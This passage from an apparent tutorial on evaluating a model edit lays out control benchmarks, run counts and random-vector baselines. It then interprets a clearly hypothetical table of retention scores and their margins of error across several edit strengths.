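| Closed-book recall | TriviaQA with no source | 0 |
| Open-book recall | The same TriviaQA questions with a source | 0 |
| Commonsense | WinoGrande | 50% |
| Logic without calculation | Four BBH tasks: Boolean expressions, web of lies, and logical deduction with three and five objects | 38% on average |
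| Long answers | GSM8K, with results grouped by number of steps | 0 |

The researcher runs the unedited model twice, the edited model at three or more strengths, and the model with each of five random vectors at the intended strength. With three strengths, that makes ten runs and 50,000 answers, 10,000 of them long. The researcher should use separate questions to choose the strength; GSM8K has 319 left over for this. The edit should apply to the same tokens in the target test and the control tasks.

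Suppose the results look like this, with chance-corrected retention in the last four columns:

| Test | Unedited score | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Random vectors, strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no source | 60% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA, with source | 75% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| WinoGrande | 74% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Logic | 62% | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
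| GSM8K | 70% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

At strength 4, the model lost a fifth of its GSM8K score and a tenth of its closed-book recall. Random vectors caused little of either loss. Recall hardly fell when the prompt included a source, so the model could still write short answers but had more trouble remembering facts. The WinoGrande score fell almost as much with random vectors as with the actual edit, which suggests that the size of the edit caused most of that drop.

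The margin of error is about 2 points on each test if pairing works as well as in the earlier example. That is 0.03 in retention for GSM8K but 0.08 for WinoGrande, where the unedited model scores only 24 points above guessing. The measured retention of 0.88 on WinoGrande could therefore be above 0.9 in reality. To tell which ability fell below 0.9 first, the researcher would have to test strengths between 2 and 4, and would need more than eight times as many WinoGrande questions to measure retention as precisely as on GSM8K.
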